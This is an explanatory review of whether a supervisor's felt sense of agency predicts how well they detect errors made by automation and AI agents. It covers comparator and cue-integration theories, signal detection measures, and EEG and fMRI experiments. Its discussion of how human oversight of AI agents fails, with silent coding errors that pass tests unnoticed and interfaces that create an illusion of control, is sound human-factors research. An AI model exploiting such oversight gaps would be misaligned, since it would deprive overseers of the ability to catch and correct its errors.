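# Whether a user's felt sense of agency predicts oversight quality and error detection

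## Felt agency, oversight quality and what prediction would mean

Felt agency, which psychologists usually call the sense of agency, is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. A driver has it when the car turns with the wheel. People who supervise an automated system, such as an autopilot, the control computer of a chemical plant or an AI agent that writes software, often have less of it because the machine does most of the acting. They still have to notice and correct the machine's errors. Whether the feeling predicts how well they do this matters in practice because a questionnaire about feeling in control costs much less than a test of whether people catch errors, and because designers can change the feeling without changing much else.

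Few experiments test the link directly by measuring both felt agency and error detection in the same people on the same task. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review the work on automation and describe felt agency as a "potential mediator" of supervisors' poor performance, but say the cognitive mechanisms remain poorly understood. The experimental paper *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* likewise presents loss of agency as a proposed cause.

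### Feeling, fact and judgement

In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard separates the sense of agency from the facts of agency (who did what) and from judgements about those facts. In the simplest case, the three agree. Someone acts, feels control over the outcome, and judges themselves responsible for it because of that feeling. But the feeling can be wrong in both directions. People can feel that they did something they did not do (a false positive), or do something and not feel responsible for what follows (a false negative). Extreme cases occur in neurological conditions such as anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand reaches for nearby objects while the patient experiences the movement as involuntary.

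Milder versions of this occur in supervisory work. An operator who nudges a dial just as the automation corrects a fault may feel that the nudge fixed it, while one who approved a bad setting in the morning may not feel that they caused the trouble it leads to at night. Judgements of responsibility can also differ from felt agency. A court may convict a defendant who denies having felt any control, and a reviewer may accept formal responsibility for an AI-written document while feeling no control over its contents.

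Actual control is what a person can change about the system's behaviour or results. Pagliari and colleagues point out that people can feel in control of an automated system when they objectively have no control, and that this illusion is common when people work with machines.

Felt agency also comes in degrees, and people can feel it at several levels at once. Haggard gives the example of booking a trip abroad with one click on a travel website, where control over the finger differs from control over the journey. An overseer who clicks "approve" has complete control of the click, some control over whether the work goes ahead, and perhaps very little over what the work contains. If a question about control doesn't specify the level, two people in the same position may answer quite differently.

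### Two kinds of measure

An explicit measure of agency is a person's rating of how much control or causal influence they felt. It addresses the experience directly, but Haggard notes that it is awkward in ordinary laboratory tasks, where "Did you do that?" sounds bizarre to someone who has just pressed a button with nobody else in the room. The question is less awkward when someone is supervising a machine, because the machine could also have caused the outcome. In a flight-simulator experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe, participants rated how far they had caused an avoidance manoeuvre, from no causal involvement to high. However, a participant who knows that the autopilot was on can work out a sensible answer without consulting any feeling, which makes the rating less a report of experience and more a judgement about the facts.

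Intentional binding is the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect. In the standard experiment, participants watch a rotating clock hand and press a key when they choose, and each press produces a tone 250 milliseconds later. They report where the hand stood when they pressed the key in some blocks of trials, and when they heard the tone in others. Control blocks contain a press without a tone, or a tone without a press. Compared with those controls, people judge that the press came slightly later and the tone slightly earlier. If someone's estimates moved by 20 and 40 milliseconds, the perceived interval would shrink from 250 to 190 milliseconds. The compression disappears when a passive movement replaces the voluntary one, so researchers adopted it as an implicit measure of agency, though they dispute what it measures. Its use in studying oversight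 is limited because it requires a voluntary action, and a person watching a system may make none for long stretches.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise automation tend to notice its failures late and handle them badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An operator outside the control loop has difficulty detecting errors, understanding the system's current state and choosing what to do next.

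Most of the explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which looked at process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and makes both tasks harder. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching may set the process oscillating on taking back the controls. It also requires knowing the plant's current state. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to learn this, but an emergency allows no such preparation. A takeover also usually comes when something is already wrong, so the work demands more skill than average.

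Monitoring is also unreliable. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance, or sustained attention to rare but important events, that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. It is also illogical for a plant's owners to install a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then expect the operator to check its decisions. The operator can at most judge whether those decisions look acceptable.

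Bainbridge makes two remarks that are closely relevant to felt agency. The first is that operators who run a process by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use to control it, but may be as poor as a passive monitor at noticing changes in the others. If so, manual control improves attention only to the part of the system the person is handling. The second is an anecdote about an automated plant whose operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. Bainbridge relates this to the importance of skill to the people who have it, but a wish to feel in charge would explain it equally well.

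In later experiments, when an expert system that helped with a navigation task failed, people with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The amount of control they had beforehand affected how much of that understanding they lost, probably because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This finding concerns actual control and leaves open whether feeling in control has any further effect.

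With AI agents, the problem now arises in office work as well as in control rooms. Sharma (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cites evidence that experienced developers trust a coding agent's plan to match what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. Sharma also argues that interactions people find helpful or satisfying can weaken the scepticism and self-monitoring that oversight needs.

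In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that the available checks did not reveal. Errors of the last kind are called silent errors, and people can find them only by actively checking. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent errors while remaining highly confident. The researchers therefore distinguish perceived oversight from behavioural oversight (what people do) and effective oversight (whether their checking could expose the problem). Because confidence in one's checking differs from felt agency, the study does not test whether felt agency predicts oversight quality, but it does give good reason not to treat a supervisor's own impression as a measure of performance.

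### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive from it four conditions that the person in charge must meet.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to stay attentive. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's attention would inevitably wander, the overseer fails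 this condition, but not because of a character flaw. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk and giving other interests their proper weight.

Sterz and colleagues require all four conditions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records that participants at a 2025 seminar on oversight took up the same conditions. The question of what makes oversight effective has some urgency now that European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

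Compared with this list, felt agency looks like a fallible impression of causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to object in a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's objections. People with such options may well feel in control until they need to use them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor design in organisations can also create an illusion of human control, by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means.

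Epistemic access is even less closely tied to felt agency. An overseer may have a working stop button and a well-founded sense of command, yet not know that the figure on the screen is wrong. If felt agency does help people catch errors, it more plausibly works through self-control and intentions, by keeping people attentive and willing to make the effort. It could also make them complacent, and the four conditions give no basis for predicting which.

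### Oversight quality as signal detection

Oversight quality is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones and corrects the wrong ones in time. Counting only the errors a person catches can be a misleading measure of how well they tell the two apart, because someone who flags every output as wrong will catch every error.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for error detection. In this theory, each output gives the overseer a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the overseer has to set a threshold for objecting. Two quantities describe the overseer's performance. Sensitivity is how well they separate errors from correct outputs, and the criterion is the threshold, which determines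 how readily they call something an error.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas. Let H be the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the person flags, and F the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the person flags by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviation units of the normal curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

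criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A sensitivity of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds of output apart. A criterion of zero means no bias toward or against flagging, a positive one means reluctance to flag, and a negative one means eagerness to flag.

Suppose that a system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and that two people review them all.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
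|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 8 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | −0.12 |
| Right verdicts overall | 84 | 74 |

For Overseer A, H is 0.60 and F is 0.10, so z(H) is about 0.25 and z(F) about −1.28, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.53 and a criterion of about 0.5. Overseer B's sensitivity is about 1.44. With only 20 wrong outputs, each estimate of sensitivity has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so the gap is too small to show that either overseer discriminates better. The two differ in their criterion. B objects more readily, and so catches four more errors but also raises 14 more false alarms.

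In this example, three reasonable scores give three different rankings. B leads on errors caught, A leads on the overall share of correct verdicts, and the two tie on sensitivity. An organisation may still have good reason to prefer B if a missed error does far more harm than a needless check. But a study of felt agency that plants errors and reports only how many people catch cannot show whether they notice errors better or are just readier to object. It is quite possible that feeling in charge makes people more willing to intervene without making them better at seeing when they should. Wixted describes testing people on only one of the two kinds of item as a surprisingly common mistake.

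Sensitivity depends on the situation as well as the person. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. When an error is silent, even a capable overseer who never runs a suitable test has almost no information for telling it from correct output. Oversight quality also includes how long a person takes and whether the correction works, which the two formulas leave out. These may matter more than the verdict in an aircraft or a moving car.

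### Three meanings of "predicts"

The statement that felt agency predicts error detection can mean three things. It can mean that overseers who feel more agency detect more errors than overseers who feel less, which a manager would need to know when choosing whom to assign to a monitoring post. It can mean that the same overseer detects more errors when the feeling is stronger, which would support offering overseers a break when their sense of control fades. Or it can mean that interfaces which produce more felt agency also produce better detection, which an interface designer would need to know.

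There can be evidence for one of them and evidence against another. In an invented example, three overseers each work two sessions and rate their felt agency from 1 to 9.

| | Session with the lower rating | Session with the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | rating 2, d′ 1.2 | rating 4, d′ 0.8 |
| Intermediate | rating 4, d′ 1.7 | rating 6, d′ 1.3 |
| Expert | rating 6, d′ 2.2 | rating 8, d′ 1.8 |

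Averaged over sessions, people who feel more agency detect errors better. The expert has a mean agency rating of 7 and a mean sensitivity of 2.0, while the novice has means of 3 and 1.0. But each person does worse in the session where they feel more in control. Expertise could produce the pattern across people, and slight complacency the pattern within each person. If a designer relied on the averages and built an interface to raise everyone's agency rating, all three people might get worse at detecting errors.

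Conversely, each overseer might detect errors best when their rating is above their own usual level, even though average ratings don't predict which people detect errors better. This can happen because people use rating scales differently, and one person's 7 may be another's 4. This pattern would not help the designer either, because a rested overseer may both feel more in control and notice more, and an interface that increases the feeling of control would not make a tired overseer more rested. A rating given after the task may also be low because the person noticed something going wrong, in which case detection influenced the rating, and the rating did not predict detection.

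The claim about designs can hold when the other two fail. Suppose a new interface adds a pause button and displays the evidence behind each output, and both felt agency and sensitivity rise for everyone who uses it. Among those users, the agency ratings could still be unrelated to detection, both from person to person and from day to day. The pause button may have raised felt agency while the display of evidence improved detection. If so, another team that copied only the pause button would raise felt agency without improving detection. To find out whether the feeling itself affects detection, an experiment has to change how much control people feel while keeping their actual control and information the same.

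## Theories of how felt agency could help or hurt error detection

An experiment that raised felt agency without changing actual control could have several results. Which one to expect depends partly on where the feeling comes from, and psychologists have two main theories about that.

### The comparator model

The comparator model grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes a process that begins with an intention, such as moving a cursor to the left. The motor system turns the intention into a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what the hand will do and what the person will see and feel. After the hand moves, the brain compares the prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. If the two match, the person feels that they produced the event, and if not, that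 feeling weakens or disappears.

Experiments with distorted feedback fit this well. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, review studies in which people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand that moved at an angle to their own. Felt agency fell in proportion to the mismatch, and people more readily attributed the movement to someone else. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a robot that modified its users' commands. Users' agency ratings were lower when the angle between the movement they commanded and the one the robot made was larger.

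Chambon and colleagues add that people notice their agency mainly when it fails. People feel in control by default, until a mismatch interrupts that feeling.

A mismatch between what a user expects and what happens can change felt agency only if the user registers it. When a program crashes, felt agency drops because the user has noticed the error. A silent error looks like a correct result, so it produces no mismatch and leaves felt agency unchanged. If the comparator model is right, felt agency cannot warn users about silent errors, which are the errors they most need a warning about.

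Felt agency might, however, fall slightly before a person can name an error. Chambon and colleagues describe evidence that people who make an error in a task sometimes sense that something went wrong without being able to report what, and that this is enough to lower their later ratings of control. But these were people's own slips, which the brain could compare with an intended action. An overseer who has not looked at the faulty part of an AI's work cannot make that comparison.

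A mismatch with the user's prediction is also an imperfect sign of error. An AI system may solve a problem correctly by a method the user did not expect, which lowers felt agency. If the user and the system misread the requirements in the same way, the wrong answer will match the user's prediction.

### Cue integration

The comparator model cannot fully explain felt agency, since people sometimes feel agency over movements they did not make. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) discusses an experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. Those who heard each movement announced in advance felt considerable control over it. They had sent no motor command, so there was no copy of a command to base a prediction on.

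The theory of cue integration treats felt agency as an estimate that the brain assembles from several sources. Some come from inside, such as motor predictions, and others from outside, such as the outcome and what the person believes about the situation. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow the mathematics from research on perception. If each cue i gives an estimate xᵢ with variance σᵢ², the combined estimate is

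x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

so a more precise cue gets more weight. Prior beliefs enter through Bayes' rule, and a strong prior can dominate the result.

In an invented example, a comparison with the user's prediction points to low control, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, while a successful-looking outcome points to 8. If the prediction is precise, with a standard deviation of 1 against 2 for the outcome, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the user feels control of 3.2. If the prediction is vague, with a standard deviation of 4, the weights swap and the user feels control of 6.8. The mismatch is the same size in both cases, but it lowers felt control much less when the prediction is vague.

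Moore and Fletcher concede that the evidence for their theory is indirect. A better test would vary the reliability of two cues separately. The simple formula also requires the cues' errors to be independent, which is doubtful when the same AI system supplies both the work and a confident summary of it.

Fluency, or ease of action, is another source of felt agency. In an experiment that Chambon and colleagues describe, participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch followed. Before each arrow, the experimenters flashed another one too briefly for participants to see consciously. When the hidden arrow pointed the same way as the visible one, participants chose more easily and felt more control over the colour, although their actual influence on it was the same. When the researchers changed the timing so that matching hidden arrows made participants slower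 and more error-prone, participants still felt more control on those trials. Chambon and colleagues point out, though, that fluency is usually a fair guide to actual control in daily life.

Success also contributes to felt agency, and in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* it mattered more than the match between action and feedback. According to *Forced Yet Free* (2026), telling people afterwards that they succeeded or failed changes their judgements of agency even when the action itself was nearly identical.

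These additions make the prediction for silent errors more pessimistic. A silent error often comes with signs of success, such as a message that all tests have passed, and the user did little except type a request. So felt agency may be higher after a silent error than before it.

### From moving a hand to reading an AI's output

Most of this research concerns key presses, tones and hand movements, and it is unclear how much of it applies to someone reading text or code that a machine wrote. *Moving Forward* (2019), a review of the theory behind the comparator model, accepts that people predict the effects of their actions on their surroundings but finds little reason to think that the motor system makes these predictions. They could come from beliefs about what causes what. The psychologist Custers has argued that such beliefs are a better explanation of how people produce distant effects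 than learned links between an action and its sensory result, though Eder disputes this in a commentary.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied the sense of agency when people instruct a computer instead of acting themselves. In their second experiment, 50 people played a game in which they pressed a key, a computer voice responded with "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the voice, which is the usual sign of intentional binding, but not the interval between the voice and the character's movement. Yet they mostly rated themselves as the cause of the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly did not when the computer had chosen it at random. The lack of binding in the second interval is weaker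 evidence than it looks, because that interval began with the computer's action and not the participant's. The ratings are more informative for oversight. They depended on who had chosen the direction, which participants knew. By the same logic, a user who gave an AI system detailed instructions may report high agency over the output whether or not it contains a mistake.

Seeing the intermediate steps might give people more to compare. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) had participants press keys that produced tones while a robot hand either copied the finger movement or moved a different finger. When the robot copied them, participants judged the delay before the tone to be shorter if the tone was expected (397 milliseconds on average) than if it was unexpected (444). When the robot moved the wrong finger, this difference was no longer reliable.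 The researchers concluded that people track each step toward an outcome, but the evidence for this is indirect, because the wrong finger had no detectable effect when the tone was expected.

AI agents' steps are often available as a log. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reading such a log missed small errors with large consequences, and that their criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked. It is hard to predict an answer precisely before deciding what would count as correct.

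People working with AI do still compare what they intended with what they got, in some form. When asked what agency means when they create things with AI, participants in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) described being in charge of the process and having the AI reliably follow their intent. They are comparing a broad intention with a whole result. Users who do this will notice if the AI writes a poem when asked for a letter, but they probably won't notice a wrong date in the third paragraph.

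Users can make a sharper prediction by, for example, calculating one answer by hand before looking at the machine's. Moore and Fletcher suggest something similar for choice blindness, in which people accept and justify a choice they never made after an experimenter secretly swaps the options. They expect that a stronger internal record of the original choice would make people harder to fool. Checking would then supply the prediction that the comparator uses, and felt agency would respond to a silent error only after someone had exposed it by checking.

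### A code review

There are four accounts of how felt agency relates to error detection, and one example helps compare them. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI agent for code that totals customers' charges, a task similar to one Dissanayake and colleagues used. The code has to treat approved, refunded and cancelled charges differently, but the agent's version pays out a refund even when the charge was cancelled before anyone collected it. The tests supplied with the task all pass because none of them includes such a customer, and the reviewer must decide whether to approve the change.

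The reviewer's company considers two new designs. One adds a screen where the reviewer picks between two plans and presses "Start", but the agent writes the same code either way. This raises felt agency without changing actual control. The other lets the reviewer edit the code and test it on made-up customers, which raises actual control.

### The engagement account

According to the engagement account, people put more attention and effort into things they feel they control, so they catch more errors. The reviewer who picked a plan would regard the code as partly their own, and so would read the refunds section closely and wonder about cancelled charges. The benefit should be largest for silent errors, because even an inattentive reviewer notices a crash.

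Pagliari and colleagues make the fullest case that felt agency could help. They cite experiments in which people monitored events under their own control more than other events, remembered things better if they had felt agency over them, and were more willing to exert effort. Brain studies also link reduced felt agency to weaker monitoring of outcomes. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that an illusion of control could keep operators engaged, though they say the benefit would have to outweigh the ethical objections. In an earlier paper, *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (2012), Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues argued that the usual explanations of the out-of-the-loop problem, such as declining vigilance and complacency, had obscured the prior question of what distinguishes a supervisor in control from a complacent one.

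Felt agency may also affect learning, because people adjust their behaviour after an error partly according to whether they think they caused it. Chambon and colleagues infer that someone who feels less control should adjust less, even if the feeling is an illusion, but they say this still needs a direct test.

But attending to one's own actions may not help someone catch a machine's mistakes. The reviewer may carefully check whether the agent followed the plan they picked and never think about cancelled charges, much as Bainbridge's manual operators may overlook the variables they are not using.

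### The reassurance account

Checking takes time, and people usually want a reason to start. On the reassurance account, feeling in control removes that reason. The reviewer who picked a plan sees the tests pass, takes this as confirmation that the plan worked, and approves the code within a minute. The illusory choice therefore makes detection worse, especially for silent errors, since a crash would end the reassurance at once. Real control could help or hurt. The reviewer could expose the fault by running the code on invented customers, but may not bother if they already feel in control.

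This fits the comparator model, in which feeling in control means that nothing has yet gone noticeably wrong. It also fits what one AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, which was that they had returned to careful checking only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Moore gives an everyday parallel in pedestrian crossing buttons that do nothing because a timer changes the lights. Most people who press them never notice, since the light eventually changes and someone who believes they changed it has no reason to test the button.

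The closest evidence from AI systems concerns trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's trust in the AI and their reliance on its answers, compared with having only the source document. It also reports poorer detection of the AI's errors. Sharma cites work in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

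But trusting a machine is different from feeling in control of it. A reviewer who distrusts the agent may watch it closely and feel firmly in charge. Checking may also depend little on how people feel at the time. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbot users check answers as a routine, whatever their level of trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people's existing views of chatbots mattered more to whether they checked than the properties of the answers did, with some people checking regardless and others trusting by default. If a reviewer always runs the same six tests before approving anything, a reassuring interface will not change the outcome.

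### The common-cause account

On the common-cause account, skill or actual control produces both the feeling of agency and better error detection, and the feeling itself has no effect on detection. For example, an experienced programmer may feel in charge of the agent because they could rewrite its code themselves, and may catch the refund error because they have seen one like it before. If so, the screen with the illusory choice would raise the reviewer's agency rating without changing detection, while the ability to run the code would raise both. Skilled reviewers would catch more silent errors and report more agency, but the association would disappear among reviewers with equal skill and the same tools.

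Each half of this pattern has some support. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-rated advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects and self-rated beginners caught 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Berberian and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment in which people had 30, 50 or 70% of the authority over a partly autonomous robot as they helped steer it around obstacles. Their felt control depended on both how much authority they had and how well they did. Neither study measured felt agency and error detection together.

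The strongest evidence against this account is that felt agency sometimes seems to change behaviour even when actual control is the same. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, although the odds do not change. Moore recounts a sociologist's observation that taxi drivers playing dice in St. Louis threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Betting and throwing dice differ greatly from reviewing code, but these examples make it hard to assume that felt agency never affects what people do.

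### The readout account

The readout account reverses the causal order, so that finding an error lowers felt agency. For example, a reviewer tests the case of a customer with a cancelled charge, sees the wrong total, and then feels less in control of the agent. A colleague who missed the error still feels in control.

If both reviewers fill in a questionnaire afterwards, low felt agency will go with good detection. An analyst might conclude that feeling in control reassures reviewers and makes them check less, although the feeling had no effect on how either of them checked. The result would also depend on when the analyst asked, because the reviewer who found the error may feel in control again after repairing the code. The illusory choice would not change detection, but it might make the ratings less useful by keeping them high after an error. Real control would improve detection to the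 extent that it let the reviewer expose errors, and each discovery would temporarily lower felt agency. A silent error would not affect felt agency until a check revealed it.

The comparator model is the main support for this account, since a mismatch must be detected before it can reduce felt agency. But felt agency also falls for reasons unrelated to error detection. *It's Not My Fault*, a study of monetary gains and losses, starts from people's familiar tendency to blame external causes for bad outcomes, even when they are responsible. If the code correctly shows that the company has lost money, the reviewer may feel less agency over the result because it is unwelcome, even though it contains no error.

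### Telling the accounts apart

| Account | Felt agency raised, actual control fixed | Actual control raised | Errors are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Detection improves | Detection improves, more so if people feel the added control | People who feel more control check more and catch more |
| Reassurance | Detection worsens | Uncertain: better means of checking, less inclination to use them | People who feel more control check less and miss more |
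| Common cause | No change | Detection and felt agency both rise | Skill predicts detection; the feeling adds nothing |
| Readout | No change | Detection improves if the new control exposes errors; felt agency then falls | Felt agency stays high until a check exposes the error |

An experiment that raises only felt agency can distinguish the engagement theory from the reassurance theory, but not the common-cause theory from the readout theory. To distinguish the last two, a researcher could ask reviewers to rate their felt agency before they open the code and again after the review. If skill is the common cause, the early rating should predict detection until the analysis controls for skill. If felt agency is a readout, the early rating should not predict detection, and the change between the two ratings should indicate which reviewers found something.

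A null result would also be ambiguous, because several accounts may be partly true. If the illusory choice made half the reviewers more careful and the other half more careless, average detection could stay the same. Recording which checks each reviewer ran would reveal this split. Some of the code should also be correct, so that the researcher can measure sensitivity and criterion separately.

### A curved relation

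Engagement and reassurance could also matter at different levels of felt agency. A reviewer who feels no control may think the code is the agent's responsibility and barely read it, while one who feels complete control may see no need to read it. Reviewers who feel a moderate degree of control would then check best.

Suppose average sensitivity (d′) is 1.0 when felt agency is 2 out of 10, 1.6 when it is 5, and 1.1 when it is 8. Comparing only the low and middle levels would support engagement, comparing only the middle and high levels would support reassurance, and comparing only the two extremes would show almost no difference. Results from different laboratories could therefore seem contradictory and still be consistent with one another.

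To show such a curve, an experiment would need at least three levels of felt agency, with the same actual control and information at each. Sensitivity would have to rise clearly from low to middle and fall clearly from middle to high. Fitting a curved line to the data is not enough, since a benefit that levels off also produces one. The researchers would have to assign people to the levels at random. Otherwise, the low group might consist of beginners and the high group of overconfident people, and a lack of skill would explain poor detection at both ends. The researchers should also ask reviewers why they missed errors, expecting those at the low end to say that checking was not their job or would make no difference, and those at the high end to say that they thought the code was fine.

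## Laboratory experiments on felt agency and attention to outcomes

The engagement account holds that people pay closer attention to things they feel they control. To test this, psychologists have varied how much agency people feel and recorded how strongly their brains respond when the result of an action appears. They call this processing of results "outcome monitoring". These experiments are the best support for the engagement account, but in most of them participants did not have to find errors.

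### The brain's response to a bad result

Many of the experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. The response to a single event is hard to see in the raw recording, so researchers align many trials to the moment of the event and average them. About 250 milliseconds after a worse-than-expected result, the averaged voltage dips over the front and centre of the head. Researchers call this dip the feedback-related negativity.

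*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar dip, the error-related negativity, which needs no feedback. It peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after someone presses a wrong key, which fits an old finding that people can correct their own slips in simple tasks without being told about them. A positive wave follows at 350 to 500 milliseconds and seems to depend more on whether the person is aware of the error. The error-related negativity and the dip after feedback probably both arise in or near the anterior cingulate cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobe, but researchers still dispute whether they reflect one process or two.

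According to one theory, the dip called the feedback-related negativity occurs when dopamine cells signal that an event was worse than the brain predicted. Its size would then depend on expectations as well as attention. Someone with a smaller dip may have paid less attention to a bad result, expected it, or cared less about it.

The signal also requires a result that looks bad, which a silent error does not produce. Closer monitoring of outcomes might even make a supervisor more confident in the wrong output. The supervisor needs a reason to check results that look successful, and none of these experiments measured whether people check them.

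### When someone else could have acted

In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) had people perform voluntary actions that led to more or less unpleasant outcomes. When another person could also have acted, participants reported less agency over the outcomes of their own actions, and their feedback-related negativity, a brain response to outcomes, was smaller. It was always obvious who had caused each outcome, so confusion about authorship cannot explain the result. The smaller brain response suggests that participants also processed the outcomes less thoroughly, whereas the ratings alone might have reflected a wish to share the blame afterwards.

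A person supervising automation is in a partly similar position, because another agent could also act. But the other agent in this research was supposedly human, and an artificial partner may not have the same effect.

In a follow-up, *Losing Control in Social Situations*, the same group (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) adapted the task for a brain scanner. Participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin and could press a button to stop it. They lost 1 to 30 points if they stopped it, with smaller losses the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 points if it burst. In half the trials a second player could stop it instead, in which case the participant lost no points. Participants believed this player was a person they had met before the session, but a program controlled the player's moves. After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8.

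The researchers analysed data from 20 people, using only trials in which the participant stopped the balloon. Ratings were 0.54 points lower when the other player was present (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). They also fell as participants lost more points, but the other player's presence lowered them by about the same amount whether the loss was large or small. If participants had been looking for someone to blame, the gap should have widened after large losses.

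When the outcome appeared, visual areas of the brain were more active in trials without the other player, which suggests that participants looked at the result more closely. The researchers had also expected a stronger response in the prefrontal areas that monitor outcomes, but did not find one. The follow-up supports the idea that people attend more to results they feel they control, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism suggested by the EEG study.

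In the balloon task, the number of bursts is a rough measure of how often participants failed to intervene in time. The balloon burst in about 10 of 30 trials when participants played alone and in only 6 when the other player was present, so lower felt agency did not come with more bursts. But the other player stopped the balloon in about 7 trials, probably when the participant was slow to act. The counts therefore cannot show whether participants themselves became more or less careful.

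Beyer and colleagues attribute the drop in felt agency to the effort of thinking about the other player. They argue that wondering whether the other player will act makes it harder to decide when to press the button, which reduces both the feeling of control and attention to the outcome. Consistent with this, the precuneus, which is active when people think about other minds, was more active in trials with the other player and in trials with low control ratings. The link with low control ratings weakened to a p-value of 0.068 after the researchers corrected for testing four regions, and a further analysis did not show that precuneus activity explained the other player's effect on the ratings.

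If the explanation is right, it supports the common-cause account more than the engagement account, because distraction would lower both felt agency and attention to outcomes.

### Sharing a decision

*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) varied responsibility across four conditions. Forty people chose between two gambles at a time while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields of their brains using magnetoencephalography. Participants decided alone, with one other person, or in a group of five that took a majority vote. In the fourth condition, another person chose for them and they only pressed the button they were told to. In every condition, half the outcomes were good and half were bad.

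Participants rated how responsible they felt for the result. Their ratings were 0.76 standard deviations lower when they decided in a pair than when they decided alone, another 0.24 lower when they decided in a group, and a further 0.96 lower when they had no choice. The brain's response between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the result also weakened across these four conditions. At its peak, this effect was medium by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 0.50).

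The two conditions may also have differed before the result. About half a second after the gambles appeared, participants' brains showed less preparation for the hand movement when they decided with others than when they decided alone. This evidence is weaker, since a two-sided test that corrected for the many time points gave a p-value of 0.09.

The experiment is seriously limited as a test of the feeling itself, because actual control fell along with felt responsibility. Participants' choices always counted when they decided alone, counted only some of the time in a pair or group, and never counted when someone else chose, so their ratings may simply have reflected how much control they had. The researchers also compared the brain response across the four conditions but didn't relate it to each person's ratings, so the study doesn't show that people who felt more responsible had stronger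 brain responses.

Participants also wrongly believed that some gambles paid better than others and that they could learn which. El Zein and colleagues accept that differences in learning may have contributed to the brain responses. They expect any such differences to result from the change in responsibility, but their experiment could not test this.

### Free choice and learning

*Control and Consequence* (Giersiepen, 2025) reports two EEG experiments in which participants had to learn by trial and error which of two items was more likely to win them money. The better item won 75% of the time. In some blocks participants chose freely, and in others the computer chose and they carried out its selection.

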